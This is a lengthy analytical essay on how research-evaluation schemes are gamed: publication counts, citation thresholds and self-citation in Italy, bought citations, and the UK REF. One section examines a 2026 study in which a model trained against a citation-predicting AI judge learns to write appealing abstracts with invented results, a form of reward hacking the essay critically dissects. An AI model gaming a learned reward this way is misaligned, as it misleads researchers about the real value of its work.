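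None of this led the government to drop the publication count. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Research Block Grants Program* shows that publications still had a weight of 10% in two schemes in 2012–13, which works out at about A$102 million. By then Australia also had a national assessment of research quality. The government removed publications from the block-grant formulas only in 2017, about eighteen years after its own paper had proposed doing so. A measure that benefits particular institutions gains defenders, whether or not it still measures anything useful.

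### The Norwegian repair

Norway introduced a publication count in the mid-2000s and tried to avoid the Australian problem. A national register covers scholarly publications in all disciplines, including books and papers that commercial indexes miss. The government used the register to redistribute a small part of the institutions' direct funding in proportion to their publication points.

The main change was to grade the places where researchers publish. Committees from each field put the most prestigious journals and book publishers on level 2 and the other approved ones on level 1. Level 2 could cover only about a fifth of the field's publications, so a committee could not promote every journal its members liked. The points also depended on the type of publication:

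| Publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

Co-authors then shared the points. Suppose five people write an article in a level 2 journal, and two of them work in Oslo, one in Bergen and two in Germany. The article is worth 3 points. Under the original rule, Oslo received 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 points and Bergen 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, while no institution received the German share.

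This kind of sharing, known as fractional counting, stops several universities from each claiming a whole paper, but it also means a university earns fewer points when its researchers collaborate with others. If the Oslo authors had written the article without the others, their university would have received all 3 points. Fractional counting can also distort national statistics. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, a mailing-list contribution to the Australian debate, Loet Leydesdorff recalls an earlier argument over whether British science was declining. He attributes the apparent decline partly to fractional counting, which treated growing international collaboration as a loss, and partly to a fixed list of journals that missed new developments.

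In the mid-2010s, Norway changed its rule to multiply an article's points by the square root of the institution's share of the article's authors, and by 1.3 if the article had a foreign co-author. Oslo's score for the same article became 3 × √0.4 × 1.3, or about 2.5 points, and Bergen's 3 × √0.2 × 1.3, or about 1.7.

The square root reduced the penalty for collaboration but also made it possible to gain points by sharing authorship. If two researchers at different Norwegian universities each write a level 1 article alone, each university receives 1 point. If each researcher adds the other's name to their article, each university has half the authors of two articles and receives 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4 points, a 41% increase without any additional research.

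The levels also leave some of the old incentive in place. Three ordinary articles earn as many points as one article in a level 2 journal, so an academic who could write four in the same time would still earn more by doing so. Within level 1, a respected journal and a barely acceptable one count equally. The levels reduce the reward for moving down from level 2, but how much this matters depends on how much easier level 1 articles are to write.

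### Norway, Denmark and the end of the Nordic counts

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Butler's results for Australia. They found no fall in Norway's citation impact and no shift towards lower-impact journals after it began counting publications. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, regards Norway's two journal tiers as the important difference. If so, a formula can pay for quantity without damaging quality, as long as it includes even a crude measure of quality.

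Two of Butler's critics objected in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the evidence in the comparison contradicts its conclusion that Norway's model worked better. If Australia's formula did not lower the country's citation impact, a similar formula might not have lowered Norway's either, even without the two levels. The comparison is also difficult because the two countries introduced their counts about a decade apart and their research systems differ in many other ways. In 2017 Schneider and his colleagues said that they had not intended to make a causal claim, although Gläser notes that their article asked and answered a causal question.

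Denmark adopted a similar system, the Bibliometric Research Indicator. Mouritzen and Opstrup (2020) studied its effects using publication data and academics' accounts. The data showed no major change overall, but the academics talked almost entirely about harmful side effects. Gläser gives other examples of this mismatch, including five historians who said an evaluation system had changed how they published, although their publication records showed no such change. A survey of researchers can therefore exaggerate the effect of a reward, even if everyone answers honestly. But publication data would not reveal that someone had abandoned a risky project or checked a result less carefully.

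Denmark discontinued its publication indicator at the end of 2021, and Norway removed publication points from its funding system a few years later. Norway had counted publications for nearly two decades, with no clear evidence of either the damage critics feared or a large gain in quality.

### Cash for each paper

A bonus paid to the author is a more direct incentive than a funding formula for universities, because the reward doesn't have to pass through a ministry, university or department to reach the author. Many Chinese universities offered such bonuses from the 1990s onwards. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected the policies of 100 of them and found payments of $30 to $165,000 per paper. In 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000.

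Most of the universities made these bonuses far larger for papers in prestigious or highly cited journals, so a scientist with a strong result had a reason to try *Nature* first. But a bonus that large can also make it worth submitting a paper that has almost no chance of acceptance. A 1% chance of $44,000 is worth $440 on average, and a submission takes the author perhaps a few days of work. The journal's editors and referees do the rest of the work and receive none of the bonus.

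Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) looked for such effects at *Science* by comparing each country's submissions and publications with the incentives it had introduced. Countries with new incentives submitted and published more. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not a higher acceptance rate, as one would expect if many of the additional papers were unlikely to be accepted. The analysis controlled for research spending, international collaboration and each country's places on the journal's editorial board. The researchers acknowledged that they could not test for causality, but Gläser points out that they still concluded that incentives increased competition.

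Since 1989, researchers in Spain have been able to earn salary supplements for publishing in prestigious journals, roughly those in the top third of ISI's ranking for each subject. Spanish output in indexed journals then rose well above its earlier trend. Butler took this as support for her account of Australia, with the difference that Spain had openly wanted more international papers. Osuna and colleagues (2011) later compared researchers in the scheme with a control group, considered other causes and concluded that the evidence did not support attributing the growth to the supplements.

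In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop rewarding papers with cash. They also restricted the use of paper counts and journal impact factors in hiring, promotion and funding. Instead, they asked evaluators to read a small number of representative works, and for many purposes the science ministry wanted at least a third of these to come from Chinese journals. This replaced an easy count with expert judgement, but it also added a new target, because Chinese scientists now had a reason to publish some work in Chinese journals even if other journals would reach more readers.

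The ban's effect is hard to tell. China's output of internationally indexed papers kept growing after 2020, but the ban coincided with the pandemic and rising research budgets, and papers still mattered for careers. A university can also stop paying for each paper but still reward papers in annual salary reviews. A better test would compare universities that had paid large bonuses with otherwise similar universities that had paid none. If the bonuses had been driving output, the first group's output should have slowed more after 2020, and its rejected submissions to the most prestigious journals should have fallen most.

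## Rewarding citations

A publication count gives full credit to a paper that nobody uses. Citations are better evidence of a paper's value, because researchers usually cite a paper after finding some use for it. But academics can influence their own citation counts, since they choose the references in their own papers and often know the other researchers who might cite them. When Italy made citation counts a condition of promotion, it gave thousands of academics a reason to use that influence.

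### Promotion by threshold in Italy

Italian universities traditionally filled their posts through a competition called a *concorso*. The word became known abroad for rigged contests and nepotism, as Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) recount in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. A 2010 law sought to screen candidates nationally before these local contests. Anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a "habilitation", a certificate of scientific maturity that does not guarantee a job. The first round, in 2012, drew 59,148 applications.

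The habilitation covers 184 academic sectors. In 109 of them, mostly in science, medicine and engineering, the national evaluation agency (ANVUR) calculated three indicators for each candidate: the number of journal articles over about ten years, the number of citations adjusted for career length, and an age-adjusted h-index. A committee of five could approve only candidates who exceeded a threshold on at least two of the three. In the other 75 sectors, such as law and economics, the indicators did not include citations.

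ANVUR originally set each threshold at the median for professors who already held the rank, so a candidate for a full professorship had to outscore half of the full professors on two indicators. The agency recalculates the thresholds for each round, so if everyone adds citations, the thresholds will eventually rise and the gains will cancel out, as they did with extra papers under a publication formula. But an academic who adds no citations will fall behind. Professors who wanted to sit on the committees also had to pass thresholds, so even those at the top had some reason to care about their numbers.

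The indicators included self-citations. Suppose the threshold is 300 citations and a candidate has 285. If the candidate publishes five papers, each with four unnecessary references to their own earlier work, the total rises to 305 without any new citations from other researchers.

### A national rise in home citations

A database can easily find authors who cite themselves. It is much harder to find a citation club, a group of researchers who agree to cite one another, because no member's own self-citation rate looks unusual. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, tried to capture both practices by studying whole countries. They defined a country's inwardness as:

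inwardness = 100 × citations from the country itself / all citations to the country's papers

If a country's papers receive 1,000 citations and 250 of them come from within the country, its inwardness is 25%. If its researchers then add 100 citations to one another's work, inwardness rises to about 32%.

Baccini and colleagues calculated this percentage for papers published between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, which despite its name has eleven members. Inwardness rose everywhere, but after 2008 it rose fastest in Italy:

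| Country | Rise 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Rise 2008–2016 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% in 2000, the sixth highest in the G10, to 30.7% in 2016, the second highest after the United States. If it had risen after 2008 only as much as the average of the other G10 countries, it would have reached about 26%. Italy also had the largest rise of any G10 country in 23 of 27 research fields.

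Baccini and colleagues argue by elimination that this was mostly gaming. Some home citations are a normal part of research and others are strategic, so a jump in the total means that at least one kind grew. Normal home citations could have grown if Italians had begun to work much more with foreigners, because the indicator counts a French paper's citation of a Franco-Italian paper as a home citation for both countries. But Italy's rate of international collaboration stayed comparatively low and showed no unusual increase. Normal home citations could also have grown if Italian researchers had narrowed their interests to topics that mainly other Italians study, but this would have had to happen in most fields at once, only in Italy, and just as the rules changed. They conclude that strategic self-citation and citation clubs are the most likely explanation.

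Italy's inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, before ANVUR announced its use of citations in 2011 and the ministry published the detailed criteria in June 2012. Butler had to assume that Australian universities reacted in advance, but Baccini and colleagues do not need this assumption because they assign each citation to the year of the cited paper. When an author in 2013 cites a paper from 2010, the citation raises the figure for 2010. An earlier version of *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* adds that the Italian rules counted citations over periods of 10 and 15 years, which made it worthwhile to cite work from before the reform. Because citations are dated by the cited paper, the indicator cannot show precisely when behaviour changed.

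Abramo and colleagues object that inwardness can rise even if home citations fall, provided that foreign citations fall faster. For example, if home citations drop from 250 to 240 and the total drops from 1,000 to 750, inwardness rises from 25% to 32%. They also object that the study did not control statistically for other influences and included many people with no stake in the habilitation, such as researchers in companies.

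The figures for individual fields support this last objection. Economics is among the 23 fields in which Italy had the largest rise, although the promotion rules for economists did not use citations. Physics, where the rules did use them, is one of the four exceptions. The promotion thresholds alone therefore cannot explain the pattern across fields. Italy's separate national assessment of research, which also relied on citation indicators, may explain part of it. Growth in Italian output may also have contributed, since each additional Italian paper can cite other Italian papers. The professors whom Abramo and colleagues followed published 23% more papers in 2013–2017 than in the previous five years.

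### What individual professors did

Studies of individuals better show whether academics respond to the rules, particularly when they include academics whose citations did not count. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2018), in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Citations counted towards promotion in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, but not in applied economics. Self-citations rose in the first three fields and did not rise significantly in applied economics.

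Assistant professors of managerial engineering increased their self-citations by 179% between 2011 and 2014, but from such a low level that this added only 0.85 self-citations per article. Full professors in the same field, who had less to gain, increased theirs by 43%. In all three fields the rise was larger among scientists with relatively few citations, as one would expect if they were trying to reach a threshold.

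Because there is only one comparison field, something particular to economics could also explain the difference. The researchers write in their summary that the habilitation "is responsible for" the growth, but in the abstract of their journal article, *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (2019), they write only that the rule "is related to" it.

Abramo and colleagues studied many more people, 15,037 professors in the sectors that used citations, but had no comparison group outside the scheme. Self-citations rose from 1.74 per paper in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017, or about 15%. Some of this rise was innocent, because academics who have written more papers have more of their own work to cite. After adjusting for that and for other factors, such as specialisation and the number of co-authors, the researchers found an increase of 9.5%. It varied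 with the professor's position after the 2012 round:

| Position after the 2012 round | Reason to gain citations | Increase in self-citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, no new habilitation | Needs one for promotion | 15.0% |
| Full professor | May want to join a committee | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, habilitation obtained | Will need another to become full professor | 4.2% |
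| Associate professor, habilitation obtained | Needs no further habilitation | 3.3% |

The first and last rows fit a response to incentives. The middle rows fit less well, since full professors increased their self-citations more than assistant professors, who still had a promotion ahead of them. Regression to the mean could also explain some of this pattern. The 2012 round counted self-citations, so people who happened to cite themselves heavily before it were more likely to pass. Their self-citation rates would probably have fallen back towards the average afterwards, while the rates of those who failed would have risen.

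Few professors seem to have cheated on a large scale. Of the 14,259 whose individual rates the researchers could compare, 41.1% did not increase their self-citations, and only 22 showed an extreme increase. Abramo and colleagues point out that academics may start citing their own relevant earlier work more scrupulously once citations count. A reader of any single paper would have trouble telling this apart from gaming.

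Two other studies broadly support the view that the response was uneven. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019) examined 35,673 articles by people who had applied in 2012. Self-citations rose after that year in 21 of 24 disciplines, but the rise was pronounced enough in only ten for the researchers to suggest that the new rules had caused it. ANVUR partly funded this work. D'Antuono and Ciavarella, whose study Abramo and colleagues discuss, compared Italian and foreign scientists on a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited researchers and found no significant self-citation problem among the Italians. But people on that list had little difficulty passing a threshold set at the median.

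The increases in individual authors' self-citations are too small to explain the whole rise in Italy's inwardness. Abramo and colleagues mention a study by Fowler and Aksnes in which about 11% of citations to Norwegian papers came from the cited author. If the share in Italy was similar, 15% more self-citations would have raised Italy's inwardness by only a little over one percentage point, but it rose by 4.7 points more than the average of the other countries. The rest must have come from citations between different Italian authors, and nobody has shown how many of these came from citation clubs.

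This matters for a stronger claim that Baccini and his co-authors made in a Times Higher Education article, republished by ROARS, an Italian website on research policy. Italy had overtaken the United States in citation impact in 2012, and they called the sharp rise in Italian impact "in essence, a mirage". If Italy's inwardness had followed the average of the other countries, with the same number of foreign citations, its papers from 2016 would have had about 6% fewer citations. That difference could change the order of countries with similar scores, but it would account for only a small part of a large increase in impact.

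### Citations for sale

Organised manipulation requires other people's help. A referee can ask an author to cite the referee's own papers, and an author who wants to be published may comply. *Exposing Citation Gaming and its Institutional Causes*, a notice from INET, which funded the inwardness study, lists a report in *Nature* that the publisher Elsevier was investigating hundreds of referees for manipulating citations.

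Editors can arrange for their journals to cite one another. Peroni and colleagues mention a case of "citation stacking" in Brazil that came to light in 2013. From 2009, several editors had published articles containing hundreds of references to one another's journals in order to raise the journals' impact factors, which measure the average number of citations to recent articles. A government agency was grading graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals in which students published, so students avoided journals with low ones, and those journals had little chance to improve. Citations between journals look more like outside interest than a journal's citations to itself, which would have been easy to spot.

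Authors can also buy citations. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi invented a scientist, created a Google Scholar profile for him, and paid a supplier $300 for 50 citations, which then appeared in published papers. At $6 each, the 15 citations the Italian candidate in the example lacked would have cost $90. Self-citation checks would not have found them, because the candidate would not have written the citing papers.

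Universities have bought citations by paying researchers who already have them. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited foreign researchers about $72,000 a year for a part-time post. The researchers had to spend only a few weeks a year on campus but agreed to add the university to their entry on a public list of highly cited scientists. Some international rankings count the names on that list, so a university can rise in them even though the research continues in the same laboratories abroad.

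### What the safeguards achieved

The most obvious safeguard is to leave self-citations out of the count. Seeber and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend giving less weight to each further citation from the same person. If a second citation counted half as much as the first, a third a quarter as much, and so on, one friend could never add more than two citations to the count, however many papers they wrote. By 2018 some Italian committees had agreed to monitor self-citations as an additional check.

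Excluding self-citations would have stopped the simplest way of passing the Italian thresholds, but it has two weaknesses. First, the article on ROARS predicts that academics would move into citation clubs instead. This is plausible but untested, and a club takes more effort and risk than citing oneself. Second, self-citations also advertise a researcher's work. Fowler and Aksnes estimated that each one was associated with about one additional citation from other people after a year and about three after five years, and those outside citations would still count.

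Better software can also exclude citations from a researcher's associates. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that identifies citations from the researcher, from co-authors and their co-authors, and from people at the same institution. One of its scores leaves out all of these citations. In a small field, though, nearly everyone competent to use a result may be a co-author of a co-author, so the score would penalise researchers there for ordinary use of their work. Alam says nobody should use the scores for hiring, promotion or funding.

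The definition of self-citation can also seriously harm individuals. Many databases count a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher for whom 92% of a year's citations appeared to be self-citations. When they checked by hand, fewer than 25% came from her own papers. Most of the others came from a prolific co-author who often cited their joint work.

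Database companies punish journals by suspending their impact factors. Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factors, did this to the Brazilian journals for a year. Suspension removes the benefit the editors wanted and warns others, but it comes years after the exchange began. It also leaves the citations in the authors' totals, so a committee that counts citations per person will still reward those authors.

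Clarivate, which took over this business, also removes names from its annual list of highly cited researchers if it suspects manipulation. It excluded more than 1,000 candidates in 2023 and more than 2,000 in 2024. In 2023 it left out mathematics, because a field with few papers and low citation rates is especially easy to distort. Detection may have improved, but the rise in exclusions is little evidence that the earlier ones deterred people.

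The Leiden Manifesto, an influential 2015 set of principles for research metrics, recommends judging people on several indicators at once, so that nobody can succeed by inflating a single number. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy shows this is not enough, since candidates there faced three indicators and gaming appeared anyway. They add that expert committees did not prevent gaming either, because candidates had to pass the thresholds before the committee's opinion mattered.

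The Italian case is a weak test of the principle. Two of the three indicators used citations, and a candidate had to satisfy only two, so a single well-placed self-citation could help with both. The third indicator offered little protection, because each additional article gave its author another chance to self-cite. Several indicators help if raising one does not raise the others, or if some of them depend on people whom the candidate cannot influence. Baccini and colleagues also did not compare Italy with a similar country that used only one indicator. Their evidence therefore shows at most that three related indicators failed to prevent gaming, which might have been more common with only one.

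### Training a judge on citation counts

Citations take years to accumulate, but AI developers can train a model to predict them and use its predictions as a reward. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had more citations, and then trained a second model to propose ideas that the judge ranked highly.

The first stage began with 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. Citation rates differ greatly between fields, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the researchers paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

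The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, but not their methods sections, data or proofs. It then writes out its reasoning and chooses a paper. It receives a reward of 1 if the chosen paper has more citations and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm that Si and colleagues used to train a model on experimental scores, then makes the reasoning behind correct choices more likely.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues tested every pair in both orders and accepted an answer only if it was correct both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The largest Qwen3 version, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The test pairs had wider citation gaps than the minimum for training pairs, which probably made the test easier. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, so general-purpose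 models already have much of the ability to predict citations.

The judge learns which features of an abstract are associated with later citations. In one example, it compared a new training algorithm with a new way of producing training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, on the grounds that such methods stay useful while data techniques change quickly. This is a sensible argument about how many people will use a paper, but it would be just as persuasive if the algorithm's reported results were wrong.

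The judge did equally well on newer work. The 30B version scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. It scored 81.4% on the pairs published from September onwards, and the underlying model could not have memorised how those papers were received because it was released before they were published. However, Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. They define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over unlimited time, so this test covers only the beginning of that period. They acknowledge that some influential papers gain citations slowly at first.

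To test whether the training carried over to other fields, the researchers trained a separate judge on computer science alone. It scored 83.3% in mathematics and 70.9% in physics, compared with 79.9% and 64.4% for the untrained model. For biology, they used the judge trained on all the original fields, and accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more correct answers out of 160. Some of what the judge learns applies to other fields, but the gains are modest.

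The 30B judge could also predict referees' scores at a machine-learning conference (88.5%) and which papers had drawn more online attention (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of transferable scientific judgement. It could equally mean that the judge has learned what makes an abstract attractive to readers, which would help with all three predictions. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs that shared an author or had closely matched topics, which makes a simpler explanation less likely, that the judge recognises the work of famous authors or institutions.

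### Ideas written to please the judge

In the second stage, a model reads the title and abstract of a recent highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up studies, each also as a title and abstract. The judge compares each proposal with the other seven, and one that wins five of its seven comparisons earns a reward of 5/7. Training then makes winning proposals more likely. For this stage the researchers used a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters, which had scored 77.3% on the main test.

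Three other language models then compared the trained model's proposals with those of the same model before training. The larger trained model won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. Tong and colleagues also repeated the training with a judge that had never been trained on citation pairs, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. The resulting model still won 73.0% and 70.5%, so most of the improvement over an even 50% did not depend on learning from citations.

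The three evaluating models were asked which of two papers has more citations, the same question the judge had answered during training. Tong and colleagues defend using them as evaluators by citing their majority vote, which was right for 84.4% of pairs in the citation benchmark. But a published abstract usually reports work that somebody has done. If it says that a method improved accuracy on three tasks, somebody has normally run the tests, so the claim is some evidence that other people will find the method useful, whereas a model can make the same claim about a method that nobody has tried.

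In one of the paper's examples, the trained model's abstract reports improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving from experiments that were never run. The untrained model's abstract also invents results, since the instructions asked for something like a typical abstract. The judge and the evaluators had to compare these claims without being able to check them. One evaluator preferred the trained model's proposal partly because it was "better-branded".

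Training a model against the judge makes the judge's errors a bigger problem. The smaller judge failed on 22.7% of the published pairs, but nobody wrote those papers to exploit its mistakes. A model in training writes thousands of proposals and learns to repeat whatever wins. If the judge overrates abstracts with a memorable name for the method, or with results in several areas, the model will write more of them, and its win rate will rise whether or not the ideas improve. We can't estimate how often this happens from the judge's accuracy on published papers.

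Italian professors could increase their real citation counts, whereas the idea model can increase only a prediction of citations, so its reward is one step further from research value. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' potential impact, and suggest carrying out some of the proposed studies. For a fair test, they could pick proposals at random from the trained and untrained models, run the studies, and have experts assess the results without knowing which model wrote each proposal. If the trained model's advantage disappeared after the studies were run, it would have learned mainly to write appealing abstracts.

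## Scores given by judges: assessment exercises and automated reviewers

Citations record how other researchers have used a paper, which can depend on fashion or friendship as well as merit. Since 1986, British funders have asked expert panels to judge universities' research directly, and have funded the universities accordingly. They called this the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) for most of the period up to 2008, and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) from 2014. Some developers of AI research systems now use a much cheaper judge, a language model that grades what another model has written.

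### How panel grades become money

For REF 2021, universities submitted work in 34 subjects. A chemistry department submitted an average of 2.5 research outputs, usually papers, for each full-time researcher. It also described its research environment and supplied several impact case studies, documents of a few pages in which the department argued, with evidence, that its research had changed something outside universities, such as a medical treatment or a law.

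Panels of mostly senior academics graded this material. A four-star paper is judged "world-leading" in originality, significance and rigour. Three stars mean "internationally excellent", and lower grades mean recognised internationally or only nationally. The funders published the share of each submission that earned each grade, but not the grades of individual papers.

UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*, a guide from the national funding body UK Research and Innovation, puts English universities' block grants at about £2 billion a year, of which REF results determine about £1.3 billion. UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* explains how each department earns points for its share of this money:

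points = (4 × share of 4* work + 1 × share of 3* work) × researchers × subject weight × London weight

Work below three stars earns nothing. The subject weight is 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for some others and 1 for the rest. Universities in London receive up to 12% extra. The funder calculates points separately for outputs, impact and environment, which share the budget in the ratio 60:25:15. It also fixes how much of the budget goes to each of four broad subject groups, so a lenient chemistry panel would take money from physics rather than increase the total.

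Suppose a chemistry department outside London has 40 researchers, so every quality score is multiplied by 40 × 1.6 = 64. If a point is worth £3,000 for outputs, £1,250 for impact and £750 for environment, which are invented but plausible values, the department receives about £723,000 a year:

| Element | Share at 4* | Share at 3* | Quality score | Points | Annual grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
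| Outputs | 40% | 45% | 2.05 | 131.2 | £393,600 |
| Impact | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 160.0 | £200,000 |
| Environment | 60% | 30% | 2.70 | 172.8 | £129,600 |

This department submits 100 outputs but only four case studies. If one output rises from three stars to four, the department gains £5,760 a year. The same rise for one case study gains it £60,000 a year, because each case study makes up a quarter of the impact grade. The funder will use the 2021 grades for eight academic years, until 2029–30, so the case study would bring in £480,000 in total. A university therefore has good reason to employ people to find and write up its best examples of impact.

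The weights for each grade are political choices as much as measurements. Times Higher Education's *Research funding formula tweaked after REF 2014 results* (2015) reported that the funder raised the weight of four-star work relative to three-star work from 3:1 to 4:1 because more research had reached the top grade. If the funder now stopped paying for three-star work, about £50 million a year would move to the 24 large research universities of the Russell Group, according to an analysis in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3* outputs*, even though the quality of the papers would not have changed.

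### Choosing the staff and buying the papers

Up to and including REF 2014, universities could choose which researchers to submit, and many left out people whose work they expected to score poorly. The funding formula gave them no financial reason to do this. Suppose 10 of a department's 50 researchers have only two-star papers, which earn no funding. Leaving them out raises the share of good papers but lowers the number of researchers, and for outputs the two effects cancel. The department would also lose money for impact and environment, because the formula multiplies those scores by the number of researchers too.

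The advantage was in reputation. If the other 40 researchers average 3.2 stars, leaving the ten out raises the department's average from 2.96 to 3.2, and newspapers ranked universities by such averages. A smaller submission also needed fewer case studies. This is good evidence for Hicks's view that prestige drives behaviour in these systems more than money does.

Universities could also hire people shortly before the census date, the day that determined which staff counted. REF 2014 asked for up to four outputs from each person, including someone who worked one day a week. Suppose a department had ten full-time researchers and 40 papers, 16 of them rated four stars. Hiring a professor from abroad who worked one day a week and had already published four four-star papers elsewhere would raise its four-star share from 40% to 45%. Its points for four-star outputs would rise by 16%, while its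 staff would grow by only 2%.

Lord Stern's government-commissioned review recommended in 2016 that universities submit all research-active staff, and that researchers who changed jobs not take credit for their earlier papers to their new university. REF 2021 adopted the first recommendation, and the number of full-time-equivalent researchers submitted rose from about 52,000 to 76,000. But universities still decided whose job included "significant responsibility for research", and some moved academics to teaching-only contracts before the census. The funders compromised on the second recommendation and let both the old and the new employer submit a researcher's earlier papers.

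For the next exercise, REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) goes further and replaces the census date with average staff numbers from routine records. Under the output rules from REF 2029 (2025), a university needs a "substantive link" to each paper. For most papers, an author must have had a research job there when the paper appeared or during the two years before, for at least one day a week and at least 12 months. A university can no longer earn credit for an ordinary paper by hiring its author after publication. Books and other projects that take many years are an exception, because the funders feared that universities would otherwise stop supporting them.

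The funders also removed the minimum of one output per person, which REF 2029 says avoids pressure on individuals, but this may bring back an old problem. A department of 40 must still submit 100 papers, but with a recommended maximum of five per person, 20 researchers could supply all of them. Departments must explain how far their selection represents their research, but panels will not score the explanation directly. EdCentral also warns that universities may return fewer research staff and concentrate on those they expect to do well. Nobody can test these concerns until the results appear in December 2029.

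### Responses to the criteria and the calendar

Henk Moed, in *UK Research Assessment Exercises: Informed judgments on research quality or quantity?* (2008), looked for signs of the exercises in almost twenty years of British publication data. Before the 1992 exercise, which asked for total publication counts, British scientists produced many more articles. Before the 1996 exercise, funders said they would emphasise quality, and scientists gradually published more in journals with high citation impact. Before the 2001 exercise, co-authorship grew, so more staff could appear as active researchers, although their joint output did not grow.

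Moed inferred the cause from the order of events, as Butler did for Australia. His case is somewhat stronger because the behaviour changed direction when the criteria did, and a general trend such as larger research teams would not explain all three patterns. The form of publication changed too. Jonathan Adams and Karen Gurney found in *Evidence for Excellence* (2014) that journal articles made up a growing share of submissions, displacing conference papers in engineering and books in the social sciences. No rule favoured articles, and the panels promised to treat all forms equally.

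In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (2023), Moqi Groen-Xu and colleagues compared British papers published shortly before the end of an assessment period with those published shortly after. They found that more papers were published before the deadline and that these papers received fewer citations.

The size of the incentive makes this unsurprising. A paper published in December 2020 could count in REF 2021 and affect funding from 2022. If its author had spent another month improving it, it would have counted only in REF 2029, which affects funding from 2030. The finding could mean that researchers published work before it was ready, which would be a real loss. It could also mean that they brought forward their minor papers while taking the usual time over their major ones, in which case the deadline mostly changed the order of publication. A study would have to compare similar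 projects by the same researchers at different distances from a deadline to tell which explanation is right.

An AI researcher can face a deadline in every experiment. Si and colleagues used 25-minute training runs, which favour methods that help early in training, so a method that needs an hour to show its advantage would lose.

Grades have risen at each recent exercise. Panels gave four stars to 17% of the work in 2008, 30% in 2014 and 41% in 2021. British research may have improved, but universities also became better at preparing submissions. In 2021 they also submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher instead of up to four. If a researcher has papers worth 4, 4, 3 and 2 stars, all four average 3.25, but the best two average 4. So some of the rise would have occurred even if the papers had been no better.

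### Whether metrics could replace the panels

REF 2021 cost about £471 million by the funders' estimate, mostly in university staff time. Citation data would cost far less, so the funders have repeatedly considered using it instead of panels. *The Metric Tide*, a review chaired by James Wilsdon, compared the panels' grades for about 150,000 individual outputs in REF 2014 with 15 metrics. Agreement was generally weak, and the review concluded in 2015 that metrics could not replace the panels.

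Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman challenged this comparison in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (2019). They argued that metrics and peer review should be compared by institution rather than by paper, because the REF distributes money to institutions. If a citation-based score typically differs from a paper's panel grade by one star in either direction, at random, it is nearly useless for telling a three-star paper from a four-star one. But in the average of 100 papers, the typical error shrinks to a tenth of a star, small enough to distinguish a department that averages 2.8 from one that averages 3.2.

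Traag and Waltman also pointed out that panels are not perfectly consistent, so no metric could be expected to match them exactly. They had to estimate this inconsistency with a model because the funders had not kept the grades of individual papers. They found relatively high agreement between metrics and panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and concluded that metrics might be an alternative to panels in those fields. The two studies are compatible, since a measure can fail for individual papers and still work for large groups of them.

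Averaging removes only random errors. If a department specialises in a topic where authors cite little, all of its papers will score too low and a larger sample won't help. The agreement may also be partly circular, since 11 of the 36 panels in 2014 could consult citation data.

More seriously, neither study could observe what would happen if citations determined funding. Italian academics cited themselves more once promotion depended on citations, and a British physics department would have similar reasons to do so. If a government abolished its panels, it could not tell whether the metric still agreed with their judgments. It could keep this check at a lower cost by using metrics for most departments in suitable subjects and sending a random sample to panels in each assessment.

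The British funding bodies also commissioned an AI system that learned from articles the panels had graded and predicted grades for others. Its developers proposed a pilot for limited uses, such as breaking ties and cross-checking panel scores. Panels would still grade articles, so the system's predictions could be compared with human grades. If the system replaced the panels entirely, it would have only old grades to learn from while universities adapted to it.

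### Do national evaluations improve research?

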